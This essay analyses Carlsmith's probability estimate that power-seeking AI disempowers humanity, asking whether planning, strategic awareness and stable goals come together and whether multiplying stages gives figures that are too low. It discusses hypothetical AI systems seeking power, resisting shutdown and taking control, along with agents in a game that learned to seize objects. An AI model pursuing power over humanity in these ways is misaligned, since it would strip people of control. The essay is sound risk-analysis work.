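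These objections weaken a popular argument for expecting catastrophe, but Carlsmith does not need a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. That claim covers a wide range of intelligent agents, while his premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems seek power in very harmful ways. Premise 5 is about their combined power-seeking. Many systems that each took a moderate amount of power could together disempower humanity, even if none of them sought that much for itself.

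### Testing the inference

On this view, capability can exist without planning, awareness or stable goals, so highly capable systems are less likely to have all three, which makes catastrophe less likely.

The possibility of capability without planning shows only that the probability of planning, given capability, is below 100%, and it could still be 99%. Translation and protein classification are weak evidence about this probability, because a system can excel at both without outperforming the best humans at strategy or research. Better evidence would be a system that did outperform them, didn't plan even when we consider all its parts together, and cost no more than a planner that could do the same work.

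Even a low figure might not reduce the risk by much. Suppose that 90% of highly capable systems in 2060 are services that don't plan. Premise 2 could still be true, because it requires only strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith already expects non-APS systems to play a key role in the economy. He gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false to cover a world where they are "basically the only game in town". Multiplying his 5.1% by the 10% of systems that plan would therefore be a mistake. A small share of planners could still make the later premises less likely, since there would be fewer dangerous systems and more non-planning systems to help people control the dangerous ones.

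Whether the estimate should fall also depends on what the forecaster originally assumed. Suppose she agrees with Carlsmith on everything except premise 2, which she puts at 100% because she assumes that capable systems plan and understand power. Her estimate is 6.4%. If she then accepts the case for separability and lowers premise 2 to 80%, her estimate falls to 5.1%. This drop is justified because she had overlooked a real possibility.

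Carlsmith's 20% already covers specialised systems and networks that don't plan, so multiplying his 5.1% by another 80% for the same reason would count the same doubt twice.

Carlsmith's 80% also covers more than the usefulness of planning, because he uses "incentives" broadly. If the cheapest way to make tables is to use flammable wood, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. Similarly, premise 2 can be true if nobody particularly wants a planner but the cheapest training method produces one. He puts the most weight on usefulness, so evidence that planning isn't useful should lower his 80% considerably, but the premise could still be true for other reasons.

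New evidence can lower the estimate without double counting. Suppose someone builds a system that does first-rate science without planning, and that this result is twice as likely if premise 2 is false as if it is true. The odds in favour of premise 2 then fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%, and the estimate falls from 5.1% to 4.3%. If the result is ten times as likely when premise 2 is false, the probability of the premise falls to 29% and the estimate to 1.8%. These figures hold the other credences fixed and exclude catastrophes caused by systems that lack one of the properties.

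The same test is harder to apply to Thorstad's doubts about goals, which concern premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith already allows for some of them. He explains his 40% for premise 3 partly by saying that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training may help a lot. He doesn't say how much this possibility lowered the figure, so readers have to judge whether he gave it enough weight. A reader who thinks he gave it far too little might cut premise 3 to 20%, which would lower the estimate to 2.6%. Adding a seventh premise about how far systems will go to gain power would count part of the same doubt twice.

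## The view that one cause produces all three

The strongest case for expecting these properties to occur together is based on which systems people will build. Several pressures favour systems that plan and understand power, so someone can accept that capability without planning is possible and still expect nearly every highly capable system to plan.

### Three routes to planning and awareness

Carlsmith describes three mechanisms that could make planning and awareness common among highly capable systems. One is that both are useful. Planning helps with large tasks, such as selling a product, and with the smaller jobs inside them, such as gathering information and dividing up resources. Awareness helps because a system that works among people has to understand what is going on and see which ways of reaching its objective are open. Anyone who wants AI to handle business, military or political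 strategy will want it to recognise who holds power.

Developers might also end up with both properties because of the training methods available. Where tasks offer too little data for specialised training, developers may train a general system first. Carlsmith imagines many agents learning by trial and error in a shared environment, which could produce planners with a broad picture of how the world works. Developers might then adapt these planners to particular jobs, including jobs that need no planning, such as sorting documents. Awareness is especially hard to avoid with current methods, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which is full of information about how people gain and use power.

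Finally, planning and awareness could be unintended by-products of sophistication. Training a system only to predict text might lead it to plan internally, because planning improves its predictions. A system might also infer strategically important facts from data that looks harmless. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who draws a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, but did so strongly enough and for long enough to produce humans, who plan.

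Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and notes that by-products are more likely if planning is useful, because training is then more likely to produce it by chance. The mechanisms are therefore correlated, so they are more likely to all fail together. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 87.5%. Under the model of correlated scores with r = 0.5, it would be 75%.

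### Pressure on tools to become agents

Some people have proposed building AI systems as tools that answer questions and leave people to decide what to do with the answers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that this arrangement is unstable because agents will be more profitable and more intelligent than tools.

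The commercial argument is that people slow systems down. If a human check takes up half the time a trading algorithm needs for each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the algorithm's speed. People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly chose among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because their human made a mistake, sometimes by misclicking.

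Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. A system that can choose its own data can pick the examples that would teach it most, instead of repeating what it has already learned. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that those games didn't contain. Branwen adds a simple proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, and it then performs as well as the tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

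*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about someone who asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, and if it is much better at the work than anything else they own, the best plan may be to let it act.

Both of Branwen's arguments support something weaker than planning with strategic awareness. Removing people makes a system autonomous, but an autonomous system doesn't have to plan. A trading algorithm, for example, can buy and sell on its own by following fixed rules. The commercial argument therefore supports planning only where the system replaces a person who was doing the planning. In the argument about learning, many of the "actions" happen inside a neural network, such as giving some words in a sentence more weight than others. A network can do this without a concept of power. Branwen also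 concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, although "the pressure will always be there".

### Whether design already requires planning

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, argues for the stronger claim that a system can't design things that work in the real world without planning.

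Suppose developers want an AI to design microscopic machines out of proteins. They might train a model to predict the position of every atom in a protein and score it on its average error. Most of those atoms are deep inside large enzymes and don't affect the design. The few that matter are at the binding site, where the enzyme reacts with another molecule. A model that treats every atom alike will work mostly on atoms that don't matter. To produce a working design, the system has to concentrate on the questions that affect the result. Soares calls this planning in pursuit of an objective, whether the system controls a robot or only gives people blueprints.

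If Soares is right, planning is part of being good at engineering, so every system with that capability plans. Carlsmith is sympathetic, but he asks whether this kind of planning would lead to power-seeking. He describes some behaviour as "sphexish", after the Sphex wasp, which is known for repeating an elaborate routine mechanically. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter but may not do other things that would help them survive it, and AlphaStar carries out clever strategies that are useful only in StarCraft. Perhaps a system could design tiny machines in the same limited way. Soares agrees that such a system would be the best known way to save the world if it were possible, but he doesn't expect it to be.

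Carlsmith also imagines a system whose only goal is to get a high rating for the design it is working on. The rating comes from a second system that predicts whether designs will work. The design will affect the world once people build it, but the first system didn't choose it for those effects. Soares replies that any system able to produce working plans is at least close to dangerous. He adds that anyone who can give a powerful system such a narrow goal has already solved the hard part of making AI safe.

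This last reply is about premise 3, which concerns how hard it is to build planners with safe objectives. Soares's claim about design bears on premise 2, and treating that premise as certain would raise Carlsmith's original estimate by little more than a percentage point. Most of their disagreement must therefore come from other premises.

### Whether danger requires awareness

Soares does not make the same claim about awareness. He thinks of a dangerous system as one that can carry out chains of thought long and deep enough to develop technologies such as nanomachines, and he says that strategic awareness matters little to this concept. He expects that an AI that killed everyone would probably have awareness. But if people instead used AI to end the period of greatest danger, for example by preventing anyone from deploying a system that could destroy the world, he thinks that AI would be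 about equally likely to have awareness or lack it.

Carlsmith agrees that a system able to end the danger might not need awareness, but he distinguishes such a system from one worth worrying about. The argument for expecting AI to seek power does need awareness, because a planner that can't model how power would help has no reason to pursue it, and he defined strategic awareness to fill this role.

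The probability of awareness also depends on which systems are counted. Even if only half of all highly capable systems have awareness, nearly all systems that seize power could have it, because systems without it would rarely try. A conjunctive estimate instead needs the probability of awareness among capable systems that plan. Soares's even odds are not quite that probability either, because they apply only to systems that people used successfully, and people might have chosen those systems for their lack of awareness.

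Carlsmith's reply holds for systems that work out the value of power by planning, but systems can also learn a similar lesson by trial and error. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world and rewarded them only for hiding or for finding each other. The agents learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith isn't sure how much planning to attribute to them, and they knew nothing about power outside the game. However, they practised over many rounds, whereas a system would get few chances to practise overpowering humanity.

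### Four possible causes of the correlation

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith treats planning, awareness and long time horizons as separate points where developers could intervene to make AI safer. Awareness again means knowing how power works, with or without planning. Whether changing one property would also change the others depends on why they are correlated, and there are at least four possible reasons.

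Scale could cause each property separately, as in the earlier example, where each has a 90% chance of appearing at sufficient scale, with or without the others. If developers stop such a system from planning, its chance of awareness is still 90%, because it didn't learn about power by planning. They could also reduce awareness without changing planning, perhaps by removing text about power from the training data. Design choices can therefore break this correlation, although limiting scale would probably reduce capability.

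Capability could instead entail planning, as Soares argues. The probability of planning given capability would then be 100%, so including planning as a separate factor wouldn't lower the product. Developers could then avoid planning only by giving up the capability.

A claim of entailment may hold for only some tasks. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rests partly on the assumption that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could accurately model power. That assumption is plausible for strategists, but Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability also covers systems that excel only at science or engineering. If 60% of highly capable systems qualify through strategy and all of these have awareness, but only half of the others do, the probability of awareness given capability is 80%.

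The properties could also form a chain, with capability leading to planning and planning leading to awareness. A capable system would start to plan because planning gets more out of its abilities, then learn about power because this improves its plans. Suppose 90% of highly capable systems plan, and 80% of those have awareness, compared with 10% of the systems that don't plan. Then 72% of highly capable systems both plan and have awareness. This correlation may look the same as one that scale produces, but here preventing planning would cut the chance of awareness to 10%. Developers could also keep planning but prevent awareness by limiting what a system's models cover, as AlphaGo's cover only Go.

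Finally, the correlation could come from selection by developers and markets, even if training doesn't connect the properties. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, for example, that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want agents. Suppose developers build equal numbers of systems with both planning and awareness, planning only, awareness only and neither. They sell all the systems that have both, but only a fifth of each other kind. Then 83% of the planning systems they sell have awareness, compared with half of those they build.

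In this situation, a cautious company could easily build a planner without awareness, because nothing about the technology prevents it. But if customers went to its competitors, the overall mix of systems wouldn't change much. To break the correlation, governments or insurers would have to change which systems are profitable.

All four explanations predict that capable systems will usually have both planning and awareness, so observing this can't show which explanation is right. Removing planning from a system and seeing what changed would be more informative. If the system lost its capability, that would be evidence of entailment. If it stayed capable but lost its awareness, that would suggest a chain. If it kept both capability and awareness, scale or selection would be a better explanation. The result might also be mixed, since more than one of these causes could operate at once.

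### The argument from capability to coherent goals

The case that the same cause also produces stable goals is weaker. A planner's incentive to protect its goals can't give lasting goals to a system that has none. The main theoretical argument is that agents become more coherent as they become more capable, until they act as if they were maximising expected utility. Such an agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called a utility, for how much it wants that outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum.

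Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is the main defence of this view. Its basic idea is that incoherent agents waste resources. Suppose a system is choosing a city for an office, and prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to Madrid, and Madrid to Paris. If it will pay $1 for each move to a city it prefers, a trader can lead it from Paris to Madrid, then to Rome, and back to Paris with $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Mathematicians have proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences like these. Developers will probably train systems not to lose money for nothing, so capable systems should come to meet these conditions.

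Riley Harris explains in a summary for the Global Priorities Institute that we could predict the behaviour of future AI this way if three claims were true: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose paper Harris summarises, argues that all three are false.

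One problem for the second claim is that an agent may be unable to compare some options. Suppose a system has no preference between protecting a forest and protecting a library, and still has none if protecting the library comes with an extra $1,000. It could trade the library and the $1,000 for the forest, then trade the forest for the library alone, and lose $1,000. It can avoid this by refusing any trade that leaves it with something worse than an option it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a formal rule, due to Petersen, that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such series of trades, known as money pumps. A footnote in *Absolutist AI* (2023) explains that these agents may follow a plan that is worse than an available alternative, but nobody can show that they must. This also weakens the arguments for other conditions, because the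 most extensive version, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, relies on complete preferences.

The drawbacks of coherence can also outweigh its benefits. A real system cannot feasibly calculate the expected utility of every option, so simpler rules may serve it better. It is also disputed whether reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, leads to agents that maximise expected value. *Absolutist AI* adds that the argument assumes the rewards depend only on how good the outcomes are. Developers could instead reward a system for following certain rules whatever the outcome.

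Even if the argument worked, we might learn little from it about goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that any behaviour can trivially be described as maximising expected utility if the utilities apply to whole histories of actions. A robot that twitches at random maximises expected utility if we assign 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and 0 to every other series. The robot is coherent in this sense, but we wouldn't expect it to seek power.

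Coherent preferences also need not be stable. An assistant could have one consistent set of preferences while booking a flight for one customer and another while negotiating a contract for the next. Changing preferences can waste money, since a system that prefers Paris on weekdays and Rome at weekends will pay to move twice a week. This creates some pressure to keep preferences the same over time, but only when the same person pays for both moves. A company that rents an assistant to thousands of customers loses nothing when its objectives change between them.

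### Why usefulness favours planning over fixed goals

Customers need a system to keep an objective long enough to finish a job. Carlsmith calls the property they need "execution coherence", meaning that a system carries out the plan it has chosen. A week-long coding project requires it for the whole week. But customers also want the system to drop the objective when the project ends or the instructions change, and would pay less for one that refused. Developers who want to build useful systems therefore have a direct reason to make them plan, but only have reason to keep their goals stable for as long as the job lasts.

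Carlsmith's examples of long-running jobs include helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio. But he sees no strong commercial argument for systems with unlimited time horizons, and thinks many tasks are too short to encourage a large-scale pursuit of power. Long-term goals could also arise unintentionally. For example, developers who train a system to be harmless might find that it tries to minimise harm even in the distant future.

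Developers also want some traits, such as an assistant's honesty, to stay the same across every job. Better training might make this kind of stability more common among capable systems, but such stability would tend to make them safer.

The probability that a highly capable system has all three properties therefore depends heavily on what kind of goal stability the argument for catastrophe requires. Suppose 95% of highly capable systems plan, and 90% of those have awareness. If the argument requires only that a system keep an objective until it finishes a task, and 90% of the systems with both properties do so, then 77% of highly capable systems have all three. If the argument requires a goal that lasts from one task to the next, and only 30% of the systems with both properties have one, the figure is 26%.

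## The objection that multiplying stages gives numbers that are too low

People who multiply conditional probabilities may supply figures that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. Someone commits it by dividing an event into many stages, some of them badly conditioned or unnecessary, and multiplying their probabilities to get a misleadingly small number. If Carlsmith's estimate has this fault, 5% is too low even though his formula is correct.

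### Trump's six stages of doom

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided the rest of the Republican presidential primary into six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive. He put Trump's chance of the nomination at 2%, roughly the product of six 50% chances, as an excerpt in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) explains. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

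Silver's mistake may have been to use 50% for every stage. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 95% of the time, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, who would pass 45% of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, but each success makes it more likely that he is strong. If he passes five stages, the forecaster should be 82% sure that he is strong and give him an 86% chance of passing the sixth. The six conditional probabilities multiply to 8.1%, about five times the result of using 50% throughout.

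Trump's actual campaign followed this pattern. The Princeton Election Consortium's retrospective *Did data journalism lose* describes his nomination as nearly inevitable by early February 2016, when almost all the states had yet to vote.

One surprising result can't prove that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Silver's error also has another possible explanation. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* blames analysts' commitment to the theory that party insiders choose the nominee, which made it hard for them to accept the polls. Someone who held that theory would have given Trump too low a chance without multiplying anything. In November 2015, Silver still put Trump's chances at considerably less than 20%. The following May, according to The Washington Times (2016), he recalled his first estimate as 5% and said the early scepticism had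 been fair.

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably pictured the Trump of summer 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, and had not asked what he would believe about Trump after watching him win until March. Knowing the rule doesn't fully protect anyone from this mistake because, as Yudkowsky points out, people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

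People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If six stages each deserve 95%, the product is 74%, but someone who gives each one 80% because it sounds more reasonable will get 26%. The effect grows with every added stage, so a sceptic who wants a low number has a reason to list more stages.

Finally, some of the stages may be optional. A candidate can lose the first state and still win the nomination, so an estimate that requires him to win there leaves out some of the ways he could succeed. Yudkowsky didn't think this error had mattered much in Silver's case.

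His other example was a web page by the programmer Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and estimated the probability of each. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business was the chance that it would fail if society did not collapse. He accepts that it is hard to adjust far enough for earlier stages, and sees this as a reason to trust such estimates less. He had tried to adjust, though, and thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

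Kaufman knew that some stages were optional, but thought the other routes to revival too unlikely to matter. He put the chance of repairing the frozen body itself below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect it from ice are so toxic. He concedes one error, which was including so many categories of "other" problems in his first version that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He had corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still objected. Kaufman also denies that he was looking for a low number. He wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

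Kaufman defends the method by comparing it to how companies predict sales. They multiply the share of people who click on an advertisement by the share of those who open an account and the share of account holders who pay. He says such predictions are fairly good, and much better than guessing the final share directly. But a company can measure each share on thousands of customers, and its figures are automatically conditional because only people who clicked see the next page. Nobody has measurements like these for AI catastrophe. The comparison supports multiplying good conditional probabilities, but it doesn't show whether people can guess them well.

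### Whether Carlsmith's 5% has this fault

Carlsmith names all three dangers in his 2021 report. People may not condition properly on earlier premises, they may be reluctant to give high probabilities, and the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false. He also warns that using too few premises can hide how many separate things have to happen. The three-premise version in his appendix, which he included partly to address the objection, also gives about 5%.

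In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objects that people who try to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% for each premise. An argument with n premises then gives a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

This is weak evidence, because many estimates would fall between 1.5% and 12.5%. Carlsmith's six credences also range from 40% to 95%, so they are not all close to 50%. And if the number of premises were mainly responsible for the result, the shorter version should have given a noticeably higher one, which it didn't. That may be only because Carlsmith already knew his answer to the longer version and wanted the two to agree.

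Soares tried both versions himself and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He suspected that he too had adjusted too little for the earlier premises. The difference is small because he gave no premise less than 85%. Adjusting too little could lower the estimate much more for someone who gives several premises 40%.

Soares expects the later conditional probabilities to become extreme, because a world in which the first few premises are true probably contains some underlying force that makes the others likely too. Carlsmith's credences don't rise in this way, and he gives premise 5 only 40% even if the first four are true. This would be a mistake only if there is such a force and he has neglected it. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says he had been considering revising the 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage and humanity losing power altogether may be more correlated than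 he had assumed. Raising premise 5 to 70% would raise his estimate from 5.1% to 9.0%.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that long arguments are suspect in general. A prediction that you will win the lottery and, soon afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you requires several unlikely events, and treating it as a single claim would hide this. In his view, a good argument has as many premises as the subject requires, and a factor that drives several of them should itself be a premise. Silver could have asked how likely it was that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, and then estimated Trump's chances with and without that advantage.

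For AI, Carlsmith suggests that the common factor might be very fast progress, a generally incompetent response from society, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he doubts that everything is connected. How hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well governments react.

### Which outcome needs many things to go right

Soares's deeper complaint is that Carlsmith broke the wrong outcome into stages. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them fails to. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his illustration, surviving until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes safety seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these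 probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stresses that these are not his own figures.

The same cautious habits can therefore produce a 5% risk or a 77.5% risk, depending on which outcome the forecaster divides into stages. Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, but Soares says this doesn't help, because in that version any one of several lucky breaks is still enough for survival.

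Carlsmith finds the example helpful but replies that the three conditions are surely not all necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The estimate depends heavily on how likely survival is when a condition fails. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, and is certain to survive when all three hold, its overall chance is 46%, about twice the original figure.

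Anyone who doubts a conjunctive estimate can check it by listing what the opposite outcome would require and estimating its probability too. If the two probabilities don't add up to 100%, at least one is wrong, though the mismatch doesn't identify which. Soares and Carlsmith still disagree about whether survival requires so many things to go right.

### Learning from someone else's correct predictions

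The idea that Yudkowsky might be right about most things differs from the other common factors Carlsmith suggests because it concerns whose judgement to trust. Very fast progress, for example, would make several premises true together, which is event dependence. A forecaster who is unsure whether to trust Yudkowsky will be unsure about many premises for the same reason, so if she is wrong about one, she is probably wrong about others. This is credence dependence, a correlation between her uncertainties about the right probabilities for different premises.

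Suppose a forecaster trusts two experts equally. The pessimist gives each of six premises a 90% probability, given that the earlier ones are true, and the optimist gives each 30%. The average for each premise is 60%, and multiplying six of these averages gives 4.7%, which happens to be close to Carlsmith's 5.1%. But the pessimist puts the probability of all six premises at 53%, while the optimist puts it at less than 0.1%. Since she trusts them equally, her own estimate should be the average of those two figures, 26.6%.

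She gets the same result from the chain rule if she updates properly. If the first premise turns out to be true, she should trust the pessimist three times as much as the optimist, because the pessimist thought it three times as likely. Her probability for the second premise is then 75%, and if that is also true, her probability for the third is 84%. These probabilities rise because she trusts the pessimist more, even if the premises don't influence each other.

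This adjustment is hard to make, because people can learn from a surprise that they were wrong without learning why. A woman might bet against her neighbour's predictions about a local election, a factory closure and the apple harvest, and lose all three bets. When he next makes a prediction about house prices, her reasons for doubting it may be as good as ever, but she should be less willing to bet against him, because he has been right three times and she can't explain how.

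People often estimate the risk from AI because somebody else thinks it is high. When they imagine one of the premises coming true, they should therefore ask how much it supports that person's view, as well as what it implies about AI. If they consider only what it implies about AI, they will set the later probabilities too low. In Carlsmith's case, this is probably a bigger source of error than optional stages, because he thinks most routes to catastrophe pass through his premises.

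General hunches can have the same effect. A person who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps may find both premise 3 and premise 5 more likely, because jumps would leave little time to make AI safe or to recover from a failure. Someone who thinks commercial incentives usually outweigh caution will tend to rate premises 2 and 4 highly. If one premise in either pair turns out to be true, the other becomes more likely.

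However, learning that a premise is true changes which experts to trust only if they disagreed about it. Someone can expect powerful AI by 2070 and still be optimistic about what happens next, so learning that premise 1 is true would give little reason to trust the pessimists more.

A mathematical result about ideal reasoning supports part of this argument. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a simple program produces an endless list of statements, all consistent with each other and with the inductor's axioms. The probability the inductor assigns to the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100%, even if none of the statements can be proved from the others.

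Roughly, the reason is that the inductor always gives the whole list at least some fixed probability of being true. The product of the conditional probabilities can't fall below that minimum, however many there are, so the later ones must approach 100%. An ideal reasoner can therefore come to trust a source that is always right without understanding how it works.

None of this means that 5% is too low, since the minimum could be one in a million. The result also describes what happens eventually, which may be long after the sixth statement. In addition, people choose the premises of an argument about AI, rather than getting them from a simple program that would continue forever. The result would apply equally to an optimist whose predictions kept coming true.

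### Evidence about how people judge combined events

The objection doesn't cast doubt on the chain rule, which is a theorem. Any fallacy is in the numbers people multiply, and there is little evidence that these are usually too low. Yudkowsky gave two examples, and in one of them, cryonics, nobody knows the right answer. Silver's estimate became famous because it failed. Nobody seems to have collected the long arguments that ended in a low probability and turned out to be right, and Kaufman ended his reply by asking readers for more examples, whether right or wrong.

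Some psychological experiments suggest the opposite bias. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 48%, compared with 50% for the first. They seem to have started from 90% and not adjusted down far enough.

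Bar-Hillel's result is a reason to multiply, because people who judge a whole story at once may overestimate its probability. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the draws were independent and the participants knew the probability of each. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether people raise their estimates for later stages enough when the earlier stages come true.

Other experiments have tested whether breaking up a problem makes estimates more accurate. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found in 1975 that doing so helped people estimate unfamiliar quantities, and many skilled forecasters work this way. When someone estimates a quantity in parts, a figure that is too high can cancel one that is too low. The benefit is less clear if every figure is too low, as Yudkowsky claims happens with long arguments.

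Breaking up a claim can also make it seem more likely. In a 1994 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people gave an average probability of 58% that a death was due to natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Kaufman's list of ways for cryonics to fail may have had the same effect, and so may a long list of ways for AI to cause a catastrophe.

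Arguments that list many routes to an outcome can make the reverse mistake and produce estimates that are too high. Suppose someone lists six ways that AI could destroy humanity and gives each a modest-sounding 20%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 74%. If the correct probability for each is 5%, the chance is only 26%. Treating the routes as independent when they tend to occur together exaggerates the risk further, because it counts the same scenarios several times.

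Pessimists can also multiply too many stages. Someone might argue that developers must solve 24 separate safety problems on the first attempt, and that even a 95% chance of solving each gives only a 29% chance of solving them all. But if one good training method solves most of the problems together, the true figure could be far higher. A critic could accuse almost any long argument, including this one, of multiplying too many stages, so the charge has little force until the critic identifies which conditional probability is wrong and why.

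### The dispute over a five-stage estimate

In 2025, the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) will kill everyone or take control from humanity. He listed five ways to avoid this outcome and estimated the chance that each would work if the earlier ones had failed.

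| How humanity could avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice dangerous behaviour in time and shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

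Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since he had explicitly assumed at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who got through the first three stages would very probably get through the rest. With AI, he argued, better methods would still have a good chance of success even if ordinary training failed. He added that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

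Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that stating the condition isn't enough. His best evidence is that the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives for the second 70% include using reinforcement learning to shape the AI's drives and training it in many different environments. Ordinary training uses these same methods, and by that stage the estimate already assumes that ordinary training has failed. Bentham's Bulldog was therefore counting the same grounds for optimism twice.

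Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. The estimate stays at 2.6%, because a 30% chance of failure at each stage multiplies to 9%, but the assumption becomes easier to question. Few people would object to a guess of 70%, but 91% confidence that researchers will make superintelligent agents safe clearly needs a strong argument.

Correcting the double counting could raise the estimate considerably. If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and companies may have been careless. If this lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, the risk doubles from 2.6% to 5.2%. If it also lowers the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 30%, the risk rises to 9.1%.

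Harms also objects to a remark that each step looks uncertain on "the outside view", meaning a judgement that ignores the details of the case. To show how this can go wrong, he imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century, because 99% feels reasonable for a distant year. Multiplied over the hundred years, this gives a 63% chance of extinction, a figure that comes mostly from dividing the century into a hundred parts.

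He also thinks the list omits other dangers, such as people deliberately using an obedient AI to do terrible harm. Bentham's Bulldog had chosen not to count this risk in the 2.6% and had estimated it separately at 8%.

Harms uses the method he is criticising when he argues that 60% is far too high a chance of a shutdown saving humanity. He says the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five chances of 80% multiply to about one in three. But these steps are surely correlated. Governments frightened enough to unite against an AI and defeat it would be unusually willing to ban the next one, so 80% may be too low for the last step, given the earlier ones.

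Much of Harms's reply criticised reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers people prefer. One commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used the name as shorthand for current safety methods in general, and Harms agreed that his criticism had been too narrow. The broader meaning makes the first 70% easier to defend, since it covers more methods, but makes the second 70% harder to defend, since it leaves fewer methods that aren't already assumed to fail.

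Harms would replace the five stages with two: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might still turn out fine. This makes double counting less likely, but it puts nearly all of his disagreement with Bentham's Bulldog into the second probability, which readers would have to break up again to find out why the two disagree.

### Applying the objection to planning, awareness and stable goals

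The objection has little effect on how Carlsmith treats planning and strategic awareness, because he already gives 80% to premise 2, which covers both. It matters much more to someone who gives each property its own probability and uses the looser sense of awareness that doesn't require planning.

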